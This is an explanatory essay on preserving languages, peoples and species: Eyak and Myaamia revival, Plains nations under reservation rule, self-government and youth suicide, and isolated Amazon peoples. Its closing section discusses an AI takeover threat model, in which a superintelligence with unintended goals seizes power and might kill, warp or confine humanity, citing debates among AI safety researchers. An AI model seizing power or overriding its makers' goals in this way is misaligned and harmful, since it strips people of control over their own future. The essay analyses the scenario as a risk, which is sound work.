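Linguists who document a language traditionally produce a grammar, a dictionary and a collection of texts, such as stories written down as a speaker told them. Krauss wanted audio and video recordings too. In 1998 Nikolaus Himmelmann proposed the broader aim of a "comprehensive record of the linguistic practices characteristic of a given speech community", a phrase Penfield quotes in *Interdisciplinary research in language documentation*. This record would include how people greet each other, argue, pray and teach. Himmelmann reasoned that a grammar is useful mainly to other linguists, while recordings of real speech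 may also be useful to historians, anthropologists and the community itself.

Even a very broad record of a language is only a sample, since a dictionary contains only the words that somebody thought to ask about. A speech community also has children who learn the language without lessons, and adults who use it when they cook, quarrel and do business. Its members coin words for new things and settle which of two expressions is right. An archive can't replace these activities, which continue only as long as people do them.

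Recording a language can take decades, as Krauss's work on Eyak shows. He turned fully to the language in about 1963, when it had six speakers, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *M. Krauss*. He later published stories, historical accounts and poetic compositions by one of them, Anna Nelson Harry. In August 2011 he was still writing the grammar, with no native speaker left to tell him whether a sentence sounded right. He had finished about 400 dense pages and had a fifth of the first draft to go.

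### Eyak after its last speaker

The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Overview of the Eyak Language* counts about 50 Eyak people and no surviving fluent speakers. An undated article by Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, counted two fluent speakers, neither of them Eyak. One was Krauss, who died in 2019. The other was Guillaume Leduey, a Frenchman who wrote to an Alaskan film-maker before he was a teenager. She sent him recordings and a few books, and he taught himself the language from them, The Cordova Times reported when he was 27.

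Leduey's achievement is good evidence that a determined person can learn Eyak from its surviving record, even though young honeyeaters couldn't learn their song from loudspeakers. Finding someone to speak it with is harder. The newspaper describes him practising with children and adults at a weekend culture camp, and an online course, quoted by the Endangered Languages Project, promised that Eyak was about to "come back to life". None of these accounts describes a family that uses Eyak at home.

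### Myaamia from the archives

Daryl Baldwin, a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, grew up in Ohio without the Myaamia language. In his late twenties he found several pages of vocabulary among his late grandfather's belongings. In *Reflecting on Myaamia Language Revitalization Efforts*, Baldwin (2026) describes how he and his wife Karen, who isn't Native, began learning Myaamia alongside their small children. They started with meals and housework because the vocabulary for these was fairly easy to put together. When the children slipped into English, the parents asked "taaniši iilweenki" ("how is that said?").

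David Costa, who was reconstructing the grammar for his doctorate at Berkeley, helped them. His sources went back to the 1600s and included dictionaries by French Jesuits, who had learned the language to make converts, according to The Language Conservancy's *The Last, First Miami Speakers*.

*From the Archives* (2025), published on the Miami community blog Aacimotaatiiyankwi, explains how this continuing work is organised. Researchers photograph documents in libraries across the United States and Canada. Carole Katz types out the faded handwriting exactly as written, a colleague translates the French, and two linguists work out what the words mean and how the sentences fit together. Speakers and other community members then decide how to use each word today. The results go into an online dictionary and a database that held more than 100,000 words and phrases by October 2024.

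In 2001 Miami University in Ohio agreed to pay one salary for three years, and Baldwin took the job. According to Miami University (2026), the resulting Myaamia Center now has 26 full- and part-time staff, and a programme for tribal students has 46 enrolled and 145 graduates. The university describes today's learners as the first generation in about a century to learn to speak Myaamia. Since 2014 the Center has also housed National Breath of Life, which trains people to revive languages from archives (Aacimotaatiiyankwi, *Celebrating 25 Years*, 2026). It now works with more than 20 tribal nations.

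Myaamia is in use again, but it is unclear how many people could hold a long conversation in it. Leonard (2011), a linguist and Miami citizen, writes in *Challenging “Extinction” through Modern Miami Language Practices* that many Miami people speak it "to varying degrees", and that a few families had begun passing it on to their children. Most of the programmes aim for a confident Miami identity, knowledge of the culture and some proficiency, rather than fluency for everyone. Baldwin now has grandchildren who have never known a time without Myaamia. These accounts come from people and institutions involved in the revival, and they give no count of fluent speakers.

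### What made the difference

The quality of the records doesn't explain why the two languages have fared so differently. Krauss could ask living Eyak speakers what they meant, an option researchers don't have with a seventeenth-century Jesuit's records of Myaamia.

Population size explains part of the difference between the two languages. Several thousand people claim Myaamia as their heritage. If one person in 500 were willing to spend their career on a language, the Miami would have several such people and the Eyak most likely none.

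The Miami also brought the language into homes before they had much of a programme. The tribe used a federal grant to hire a language clerk, Julie Olds, in 1996. It also directs the work of the Center, although a university houses the Center. Luck played a part too. In the spring of 2001 Baldwin, who had four children and little income, told Olds he couldn't go on, and she had one more idea, to call the university.

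### How linguists grade a language's health

In 2003 experts working for UNESCO published nine factors for judging a language's vitality. The first is whether parents pass it on to their children. Documentation is among the others, as are the number of speakers, their share of the community, the settings in which they use the language, official policy, and the community's own attitude. Assessors score every factor except the number of speakers from 0 to 5, and the experts warned against simply adding up the scores. A total would have hidden Eyak's situation in 2007, when the language would have scored well on documentation but only 1 on transmission to children because its one remaining native speaker was an old woman.

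The Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale, or EGIDS, assigns every language a level. Level 0 is for international languages such as English. The next few levels depend on use in government, work, the media and schools. From level 6 onward, the level depends mainly on which generations still speak the language.

| EGIDS level | Who uses the language |
|---|---|
| 6a | All generations, and children learn it at home |
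| 6b | All generations, but it is losing speakers |
| 7 | Adults of parenting age, who don't pass it on |
| 8a | Only the grandparents' generation and older |
| 8b | A few old people with little chance to speak it |
| 9 | Nobody fluently, though a community still identifies with it |
| 10 | Nobody, and no community identifies with it |

A simple calculation shows why transmission matters more than the number of speakers. If a community stays the same size and a share p of its children learn the language in each generation, the number of speakers after t generations is roughly

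N(t) = N(0) × p^t

A village language with 300 speakers would stay at 300 if every child learned it, while a language with 250,000 speakers that reached only one child in five would fall to 80 after five generations. Real languages follow a similar pattern. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021), Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues point out that Neko and Mato, in Papua New Guinea, have only hundreds of speakers each but aren't considered endangered. Domari has over a quarter of a million speakers but is endangered because adults aren't reliably passing it on.

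A language can have speakers for decades after children stop learning it. Myaamia still had some in 1930, and the last died about 60 years ago. If the university's figure is right, children had stopped learning the language some 40 years before those last speakers died.

An essay in a volume edited by Mihas, Perley and colleagues criticizes these scales, arguing that labels such as "extinct" limit what activists and linguists attempt. The designers of EGIDS partly anticipated this objection by giving its lower levels a second set of names, such as "reawakened", for languages being revived.

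### How many languages may fall silent

Bromham and colleagues used EGIDS to assess 6,511 spoken languages and found 37 per cent at level 6b or worse. They tested 51 possible predictors, allowing for the tendency of neighbouring and related languages to be similarly endangered. The best model explained 34 per cent of the variation in endangerment. Languages with fewer speakers were at greater risk, as were those in areas with many roads and in countries where people spend more years at school. Languages that bordered many others were at lower risk on average. This suggests that contact with another language is not usually harmful in itself, and that people can learn another language without giving up their own.

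The schooling result comes from national averages, so it can't show what happens in a particular classroom. But it fits a local study in northern Australia, where people with more schooling used less of their community's language, and it fits what many Native Americans remember about boarding schools. *Refusing “Endangered Languages” Narratives* (Leonard, 2023) quotes an elder from Warm Springs in Oregon who spoke only a Native language until teachers, in the elder's words, "beat it out of me".

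The team projected future losses from the number of speakers of each language and their likely ages. Without new efforts to teach children, the rate of loss would at least triple within 40 years. By the end of the century at least 1,500 languages would have no first-language speakers, nearly five times as many as now. Krauss had predicted in 1992 that the coming century would see the death or doom of 90 per cent of the world's languages. The two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because Krauss included languages that children would merely have stopped learning. Bromham's team also assumed that every language now passed on reliably would stay that way, so their forecast is closer to a minimum.

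About a third of those 1,500 languages have little or no documentation. Most of these still have living first-language speakers, but if nobody records the languages in time, the speakers' descendants won't be able to revive them from documents the way the Miami did.

### Are languages like species?

Krauss called a language that children no longer learn "moribund" and compared it to a species that can't reproduce. By his count, 149 of the 187 Native languages still spoken in the United States and Canada were moribund. At the time, official lists classed only 7.4 per cent of mammals and 2.7 per cent of birds as endangered or threatened, yet hundreds of organisations worked to save animals and very few worked to save languages.

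Adult speakers with no young learners resemble an ageing herd that has stopped breeding. The comparison fails for bilingual speakers, because an animal can't belong to two species. *Language endangerment*, a review of methods from conservation biology, finds that Red List criteria and models of population viability may be much less useful for languages than the statistical methods biologists use to compare many species.

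The largest difference is that a language can return after its last speaker dies. Leonard therefore objects to the word "extinct" and prefers "sleeping". Linguists had declared Myaamia extinct, and some still called it that after people were speaking it again. In 2007 a twelve-year-old at a Miami language camp asked how she could be speaking a dead language. The label can also do practical harm, since few funders will pay for lessons in a language they believe is gone for ever.

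Leonard quotes Krauss's line about doomed languages as an example of this way of talking. But a sentence later, Krauss added that languages differ from species because people can sometimes revive them, as they did Hebrew. Myaamia is arguably a better example than Hebrew, because Jews kept praying and writing in Hebrew during the centuries when nobody spoke it at home. Leonard's second objection, that saying a language "disappeared" leaves out whoever suppressed it, is harder to answer. Those who suppressed Myaamia included a government that twice forced many Miami from their land and sent children to schools that punished them for speaking the language.

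### Whether people may let a language go

Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who had worked in East Africa, thought campaigners for endangered languages were overstepping. In *Another view of endangered languages* (1992), he pointed out that Tanzania was using Swahili to unite the country and regarded tribalism as a threat, so a visiting linguist who promoted tribal languages there would not be acting responsibly. He also described a speaker of Dahalo, a small Kenyan language, who was proud that his sons had been to school and spoke only Swahili. Ladefoged didn't feel entitled to tell him he was wrong. Mufwene, in *Language Endangerment*, credits Ladefoged with asking what a community gains by changing its language, a question most writers on the subject had neglected.

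Ladefoged is right that people have no duty to keep speaking a language for the sake of linguists. Parents who want their children to find work have more right than a researcher who wants data to decide which language the children speak. But his argument is weaker where people had no real choice, as in the boarding schools, and he tends to assume that learning Swahili means giving up Dahalo. Bromham and colleagues cite research finding that children taught partly in their first language typically do better at school and don't fall behind in the national language.

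Parents who stop using a language also decide for descendants they will never meet. Baldwin's grandfather wasn't raised to speak Myaamia, but Baldwin wanted the language badly enough to change careers. A record doesn't force anyone to keep speaking a language, but it leaves later generations free to take it up again.

### Zombie voices and the case for records

The anthropologist Bernard Perley, who is Maliseet, attacked the recording effort in his 2012 essay *Zombie Linguistics*. He argued that the media describe an expert who tapes a last speaker as "saving the language", when the tapes hold only "zombie voices", neither alive nor dead. He worried that people would treat the recording as a substitute for speech and neglect those who are trying to use the language. An Australian newspaper had provided an example that February with the headline "Cyber zoo to preserve endangered languages".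 PARADISEC's *Get stuffed endangered languages!* (2012), a post on the language archive's blog, objected strongly to the headline.

Documenters reply that revival needs records. Krauss argued that a language must vanish permanently without them, but that a community with records can keep its language in ceremonies or schools and later expand it into everyday speech if enough people want to. Leonard accepts much of this, writing that a community can start using its language again as long as it has records and "people who are able and empowered to do this work".

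Perley's criticism therefore applies best to how linguists and funders divide their effort. Money spent on recording the last speaker may be wasted if none is left for the first new learners. But when a language has only two elderly speakers, recording has to come first, because teaching can still start after they die. Eyak had its recordings by 2008, but since then it has had too few people to use them.

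### Machines that transcribe, and who controls them

Linguists record far more speech than they can write down, because an hour of tape can take dozens of hours to transcribe and translate. Seifart and colleagues (2018) call this the "transcription bottleneck". Software is starting to reduce the work. In November 2025 Meta released speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had covered before. Users can extend the models to another language with a few transcribed recordings, though old field tapes with poor sound are likely to give worse results.

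Transcription would help Eyak, which has hours of recordings, more than Myaamia, where the slow step is Katz's reading of old handwriting. Transcripts make an archive easier to search and to turn into lessons, but they don't give a learner anyone to talk to. A chatbot might, in a limited way, though one that spoke in Marie Smith Jones's voice would come very close to what Perley described.

Communities have begun to set terms for such tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser from recordings that Māori speakers had contributed, and it licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. Communities need to set such terms early, because they can't easily withdraw recordings once a company has trained a model on them. The Miami keep their scans and translations in a database run from the Myaamia Center. The community's own researchers use the archive,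 and the dictionary is open to learners.

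## Peoples confined to reservations: the bison nations of the Great Plains

The Miami could direct the revival of their language because they still had a tribal government. The Native nations of the Great Plains also kept their governments, though for about a century federal officials controlled much of what they could do. Any comparison between their reservations and a zoo is about what a powerful state did to these peoples, and does not liken them to animals. These nations signed treaties and took the United States to court, and today they run schools, police forces and colleges.

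### The end of the herds

People had hunted bison for at least 10,000 years before Europeans settled the plains. They ate the meat, made clothing and shelter from the hides and tools from the bones, and mixed dried meat with fat and berries to make pemmican, which kept for years. In the late 1860s the Lakota, Cheyenne, Kiowa, Comanche and others signed treaties with the United States. They gave up large areas of land in return for yearly payments and an exclusive right to hunt the herds, according to *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023).

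In 1871 tanners in England and Germany learned to make commercial leather from bison hides. Hide hunters came to the plains in large numbers, and in 1875 alone traders shipped about a million hides to England and France. The government did not enforce the treaties. Army commanders encouraged the killing because they believed Native people would not settle on reservations while there were bison to hunt. The bison population fell from about eight million to fewer than 500, and the Lakota held their last hunt in 1882.

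The Lakota writer Luther Standing Bear recalled the carcasses from his childhood in *The Plains Were Covered with Dead Bison*. Plenty Coups, a Crow chief, said that when the buffalo went away "the hearts of my people fell to the ground". Ostler (1999) finds in *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan* that Lakota and Nakota people explained the loss of the bison in several ways, which changed over time and did not always conflict with Western explanations. Some hoped that the Ghost Dance, a religious movement, would bring the herds back. In December 1890, during a campaign to suppress it, soldiers killed at least 250 Lakota at Wounded Knee.

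### Rations, agents and schools

Wyoming Public Media (2023) reported that some communities ate their horses, rotting food and even old clothing. About 600 Blackfeet starved in the winter of 1883–84. The government provided rations but could also withhold them. In 1876 Congress cut off the Lakota's rations until they gave up the Black Hills, which an 1868 treaty had guaranteed them. Charles Eastman, a Dakota doctor who came to the Pine Ridge reservation in 1890, later wrote that officials had repeatedly reduced the rations and ignored protests.

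A federal official called an agent ran each reservation. People generally needed the agent's permission to leave, and Congress did not confirm their freedom of movement until 1940. The government promoted farming, and some agents resisted cattle ranching, which would have suited many former bison hunters. From 1883, federal rules banned the Sun Dance and other ceremonies.

The government sent Plains children, like Miami children, away to boarding schools, which banned their languages and gave them English names. Standing Bear joined the first class at the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania in 1879 and chose his new name by pointing at a blackboard he couldn't read. He later wrote that nearly half the Plains children there had died within three years. The Ojibwe historian Brenda Child has used families' letters to show how parents pleaded with such schools to send sick or homesick children home.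 In 2024 the Interior Department counted 417 federal boarding schools and at least 973 deaths.

### A ward under a guardian

The legal theory behind this control came from *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), a case about a people far from the plains. Georgia had extended its laws over Cherokee territory, and the Cherokee asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop it. They sued as a foreign nation because the Constitution lets foreign states bring such cases directly to the Court. Chief Justice John Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" whose relations to the United States "resemble that of a ward to his guardian". The Court therefore held that the Cherokee were not a foreign nation and refused to hear their case.

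Comparing the Cherokee to a ward and the United States to their guardian was a poor analogy. A guardian manages a child's affairs for the child's benefit, answers to a court and loses the power when the child grows up. The United States wanted the Cherokee's land and had set no date for their dependence to end, and the Cherokee were already adults with a written constitution and a newspaper.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in the Cherokee's favour. Georgia had sentenced a Vermont missionary to hard labour for living among them without a state licence, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Tribes still rely on that ruling against state governments. It didn't protect the Cherokee from the federal government, which forced them west in 1838, and about 4,000 died.

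In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court applied the idea of wardship to the peoples of the plains. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa and their neighbours could lose reservation land only if three quarters of their adult men agreed. Congress opened the land to settlers without the required signatures, and the Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty.

Wardship did give tribes one useful argument, that a guardian has duties. Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued the government in 1996 for mismanaging money it held for individual Native landowners. In 2009, more than a century after it began holding the money, the government agreed to settle for $3.4 billion.

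### Measuring the loss

Feir and colleagues compared the bison nations with Native nations that had never relied on bison. They counted a nation as exposed to the slaughter if its homeland overlapped the herds' range in 1870 and bison had been one of its main foods. Location alone would have been a poor measure of exposure, because the Mandan lived among dense herds but were mostly farmers.

For the years around the slaughter, the researchers used the heights of nearly 9,000 Native people, which the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team had collected between 1889 and 1903. Height is a rough record of how well a person ate in childhood. The calculation was

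effect = (change in height in bison nations) − (change in height in other nations)

where each change is the difference between people born before and after the bison disappeared. Subtracting the second change removes whatever was happening to Native people everywhere. The researchers set the dividing line at 1886, three years after the last herds, to allow for stored pemmican.

Before the slaughter, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 cm taller than people in the other nations. Afterwards they lost between 2 and 3 cm relative to them, almost the whole advantage. Boas's sample was not random, and it included only survivors. If the children who died would have been short, the true effect on height was larger.

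The 1900 census also shows that, among mothers born after the slaughter began, child survival was about 16 percentage points lower in the bison nations. People born there after the bison had gone were nine points more likely to be female, which is a sign that their mothers were hungry, because male fetuses and newborns are more fragile. Working-age men in these nations were 19 points less likely to report an occupation.

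Between 1945 and 2019, income per person on the bison nations' reservations averaged about 25 per cent less than on other reservations, a difference of $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars. This understates the harm colonisation did to them, because the other Native nations had also lost land and children.

Because the comparison is between only two groups of nations, some other difference between them could be responsible for the gap. Feir and colleagues tested many other explanations, including terrain, wars, railways, the quality of farmland and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, and none explained it. They think a lack of credit made the gap last. Bison nations that were further from a bank in 1870 have lower incomes today, even allowing for how densely settled their regions were. By 1930 men from the bison nations were as likely as other Native men to work in agriculture, which the government financed,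 but less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction. Cobell had reached a similar view from experience. After the only bank on the Blackfeet reservation closed, she helped the tribe open its own in 1987.

### Getting powers back

Federal policy reduced tribal land and authority for another half-century after the slaughter. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into private plots and let settlers buy the remaining land, and Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Congress then stopped the division and encouraged tribes to adopt constitutions, though under close federal supervision. But in 1953 it began to end its recognition of some tribes. Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, asked in 1969 for "a cultural leave-us-alone agreement".

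President Nixon rejected the 1953 policy the next year, and in 1975 President Ford signed the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act. The act committed the government to "maximum Indian participation" in governing and educating Native people, according to Indian Country Today. It also lets a tribe take over a federal programme, such as a clinic, a school or a police force, and receive the money the agency would have spent on it.

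Cornell and Kalt argue in *American Indian Self-Determination* (2010) that self-rule is the only federal policy that has significantly improved poor social, cultural and economic conditions in Native communities. They argue this is because people make better decisions when they have to live with the results. Consistent with this, the economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves found in a 1994 study of tribal forests that timber operations became more productive and got better prices as tribal foresters replaced federal ones.

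Reservation incomes also grew quickly in the 1990s. Casinos, which Congress had allowed in 1988, account for only part of this growth. Jonathan Taylor and Kalt found that real income per person rose by 36 per cent on reservations with gambling and by 21 per cent on those without, compared with 11 per cent nationally.

This evidence is only suggestive. The tribes that take over their own forests may have been better organised to begin with, and all of them started from a very low level. In 2000, 39 per cent of reservation residents were still poor and their incomes were less than half the national average. Feir and colleagues also found that the gap between the bison nations and others hardly changed when they allowed for which nations had adopted a constitution under the 1934 law or taken over their health care and other services. A shortage of self-government therefore can't explain why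 the bison nations are poorer than other tribes, though self-government may still have benefits.

Self-rule also depends on Congress, which can still limit it. Cornell and Kalt examined thousands of bills since 1970 and report that both parties generally supported self-rule for decades, but that Republican support fell sharply from the late 1990s.

### Community control and youth suicide

Canada also confined Indigenous peoples to small reserves and sent their children to residential schools. Chandler and Lalonde (1998), in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, examined suicides between 1987 and 1992 in British Columbia's 196 First Nations communities. The yearly rate among Native people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. But that average was misleading, because 111 of the communities had no youth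 suicides.

The two psychologists suspected that young people are at greater risk when they can't see themselves as part of a community with a past and a future. They looked for six signs that a community was rebuilding that continuity.

| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year, with marker | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Control of schooling | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
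| Control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Communities with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides. These rates are based on small numbers. Only 2,201 young people lived in self-governing communities, so their rate of 18.2 represents two deaths in five years. The rate in the other communities would have produced about 13 deaths. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but a single cluster of deaths would have changed it greatly.

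*Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 2008) found the same pattern from 1993 to 2000. It added two markers, local control of child services and a council with a majority of women. Each of the original six markers was again associated with lower suicide rates, and communities with all eight had no suicides. Poverty, an obvious alternative explanation, was only weakly correlated with suicide (0.11).

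None of this proves that self-government prevents suicide. A community that is already doing well may find it easier to win powers from the government, and Chandler and Lalonde accept that a third factor could explain both self-government and lower suicide rates. Their data also cannot separate the effect of self-government from that of the other five original markers, because all but two of the self-governing communities had all five. A critical review listed by suicideinfo.ca calls the findings flawed and warns against generalising from incomplete data.

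It is also unclear how much the markers have to do with culture. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (2014) suggests that they may partly measure local autonomy, which seems right because five of the six concern control over land, government or services. An analysis by Chandler, Lalonde and Darcy Hallett did find very few youth suicides in communities where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their own language. But *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* found no protective effect when parents said their children valued their cultural identity.

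Inuit communities in northern Canada are the hardest case for the theory. All four Inuit regions have settled their land claims, most have substantial local government, and Inuit languages remain strong in several of them. Yet suicides there rose from about 60 per 100,000 people a year in 1989–93 to 112 in 1999–2003, according to *Suicide in Inuit Nunaat* (Penney, Senécal and colleagues, 2008). Rates were higher in communities where more people hunted and spoke an Inuit language, and lower where more young people attended school, more adults had jobs, and more residents spent at least a month of the year on the land.

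Timing may account for part of this. Nunavut's government dates only from 1999, and Penney and colleagues cite Jack Hicks's theory that suicide rises in the generation born while a state is forcing rapid change on a people. New institutions can't quickly undo what happened to the parents of today's teenagers. Still, the Inuit figures show that land claims and a living language are not always enough.

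Tribal control can also help more directly, because a government with its own health service can respond to the problems it finds. The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona set up a system to monitor suicidal behaviour among its members, and *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* credits the system with reducing adolescent suicide attempts and deaths between 2001 and 2014.

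### What a population count misses

The US census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900. In 2020, 9.7 million people described themselves as wholly or partly Native American. Some of that growth comes from people who would not have called themselves Native in earlier censuses, but some is a real recovery in population. In *The Heartbeat of Wounded Knee* (2019), the Ojibwe writer David Treuer objects to histories that treat 1890 as the end of Native life and leave out what Native people have built since.

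Bison numbers have also recovered. North America has roughly half a million, but most live in fenced commercial herds, and no nation could live by following them. Several tribes are rebuilding their own herds, and in 2023 the Blackfeet released bison to roam freely near Glacier National Park.

Land has been harder to recover than population. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had taken the Black Hills without fair payment and upheld an award of more than $100 million. The Sioux nations have refused the money because accepting it would mean giving up their claim to the hills. With interest, the award has grown to well over a billion dollars. A census doesn't measure the loss of land, or whether a people makes its own laws or lives under an agent's rules.

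### Peoples left alone

Some small peoples, mostly in the Amazon, still avoid contact with outsiders. Survival International, which campaigns for them, counted at least 196 such groups in 2025. They find their own food, teach their own children and answer to no government agent, freedoms that the reservations took from the Plains nations. But most live inside states that claim their land and could end their isolation at any time.

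India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose people have driven off visitors with arrows. Brazil has had a policy of avoiding contact with isolated peoples since 1987. Where the country has not formally marked out a group's territory, its Indigenous agency uses temporary orders to keep loggers and ranchers away. In 2021, under a president hostile to Indigenous reserves, the agency extended the order protecting the Piripkura by only six months. The isolated Piripkura had no way to object and probably did not know the order existed. Philosophers who study domination would say that the Piripkura were subject to the government's power even while it left them alone.

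The anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert Walker argued in 2015 that governments should make carefully planned contact, with doctors present, because small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run. Critics reply that these groups have clearly refused contact and that it has often been deadly. About half of the Nahua of Peru died within a few years of meeting loggers in 1984, mostly from respiratory infections.

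Protection can also come too late to save a people. In the state of Rondônia, settlers had killed all but one member of a small people by the mid-1990s. The survivor, a man, rejected every attempt at contact, so Brazil's Indigenous agency closed about 8,000 hectares of forest to outsiders and occasionally left him tools and seeds. He hunted, planted gardens and built huts there until he died in 2022. Nobody learned his name or his language.

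## Humanity kept alive by a superintelligence

The isolated peoples of the Amazon survive partly because far stronger governments have mostly decided to leave them alone. Some writers on AI think all of humanity could end up in a similar position. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

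In this hypothetical case, an AI far more capable than people has taken nearly all power and has goals its makers never intended. It might still keep some people alive, but most of the many ways to do that leave out a great deal.

Estimates of whether anyone would survive rest on judgement and differ widely. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. Together, these figures imply that about half of everyone alive would be expected to die (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. A critic of Greenblatt's figures argues that people would fight back as soon as the AI began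 to wreck their environment, so a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them.

### How little kindness would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that an AI might spare people even if it cared about them only very slightly. He measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. Commenting on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and people willingly spend far more than that to respect gods they don't believe in.

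Christiano has several reasons for expecting an AI to be at least that kind. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would give weaker creatures much more than a millionth of their resources. Minds produced by a messy process tend to have many separate preferences, so there are many chances for one of those preferences to be kind. Evolution didn't select humans for kindness to other species, whereas developers train AI systems to imitate people and to treat them well. Training would also do little to remove a preference so weak that it rarely affected the system's behavior.

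Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources, used in exactly the right way, could give people now alive an enjoyable future. He doubts that the AI would use them that way, because there are so many ways to satisfy someone's preferences. It might grant wishes that only the most careful people could use without ruining themselves. It would also have to decide whether to go by what people say they want, how they behave, or what they would want after long reflection, and whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

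Soares also objects that humans themselves aren't kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if they met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it asked for. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures capable of friendship. An AI's small budget for helping people could likewise go to a related project that it preferred.

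Christiano replied that most people who learned that some creatures hated their help would try to help in another way. He argued that helping someone usually includes respecting their independence, and that you don't need a perfect theory of their wishes to see that they would rather not die. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people alive but warp them, instead of killing them. More people would survive that way, but the outcome would still be far from the one Christiano had in mind.

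The history of the reservations counts against the idea that a powerful helper will listen. Lakota and Blackfeet people could tell federal officials what they wanted, and the government still banned their ceremonies and sent their children to boarding schools. Officials also wanted Native land, and an AI with the rest of the universe to use might have no such motive. But the schools cost the government money, and many of the people who ran them believed they were improving the children.

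### What people do with the nature they protect

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people preserve the parts of nature they find beautiful or interesting. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many would happily be rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

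People might also alter much of what they kept. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. With good enough technology, people might redesign such parasites to numb their hosts or to lay their eggs in plants. An AI with a similar urge to preserve humanity might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find these parasites, and produce a new breed of people without music or loneliness.

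This has precedent, since the United States wiped out its screwworms in the twentieth century by releasing sterilised males. But conservationists have a better record than the argument implies. Zoos keep tree snails and small brown fish that hardly anyone visits. Taronga's keepers taught honeyeaters the full song even though the wild birds had switched to a shorter one, and hatchery managers regard adaptation to captivity as a failure. All of them act on the principle that a species should stay roughly what it was. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that nobody has shown why an AI would hold that principle.

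A keeper can also change the animals or people it keeps without meaning to. Steelhead bred in tanks did worse in rivers after only a generation or two, though no one intended this. People whom an AI fed and housed for centuries would probably change too, starting with what they taught their children.

### What each form of survival would cost

Greenblatt assumes that an AI in full control would probably expand its industry very fast, and that the heat and pollution could make the Earth uninhabitable. To keep people alive, the AI would have to slow down, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

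Any delay leaves an AI with fewer resources, because the expanding universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe is lost this way each year. At that rate, an AI that waited a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever use. This agrees with Greenblatt's guess that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of those resources.

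Some options would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. An AI could let the environment collapse and keep people in shelters. It could also scan their brains and run them as uploads, which are digital copies of minds.

| What the AI keeps | Share of its resources | Closest form of conservation |
|---|---|---|
| People and the Earth's environment | Probably under a billionth | Protection in the wild |
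| People in shelters | Less than that | Captivity |
| Running uploads | Perhaps a trillionth | Captivity, without bodies |
| Brain scans that nobody runs | Less again | A frozen zoo |

The first three rows follow Greenblatt. The last is an inference, since a file that nobody runs needs only storage.

Sustaining a living planet takes more energy than sustaining only its inhabitants. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth provides roughly 200,000 times as much. Keeping people in shelters would take far more than 800 gigawatts, because growing food wastes most of the energy put into it, but still only a small fraction of that sunlight. Even all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is only one part in 2.2 billion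 of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that keeping humanity alive would take a superintelligence few resources, but they point out that people leave undone countless things that would take little effort. Hardly anyone gives the nearest anthill the little sugar it would take to keep it well fed. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would also have to make an effort to spare the Earth. It would need to keep a gap in the panels that moved with the Earth, although panels closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster, and aim the panels' waste heat away from the planet.

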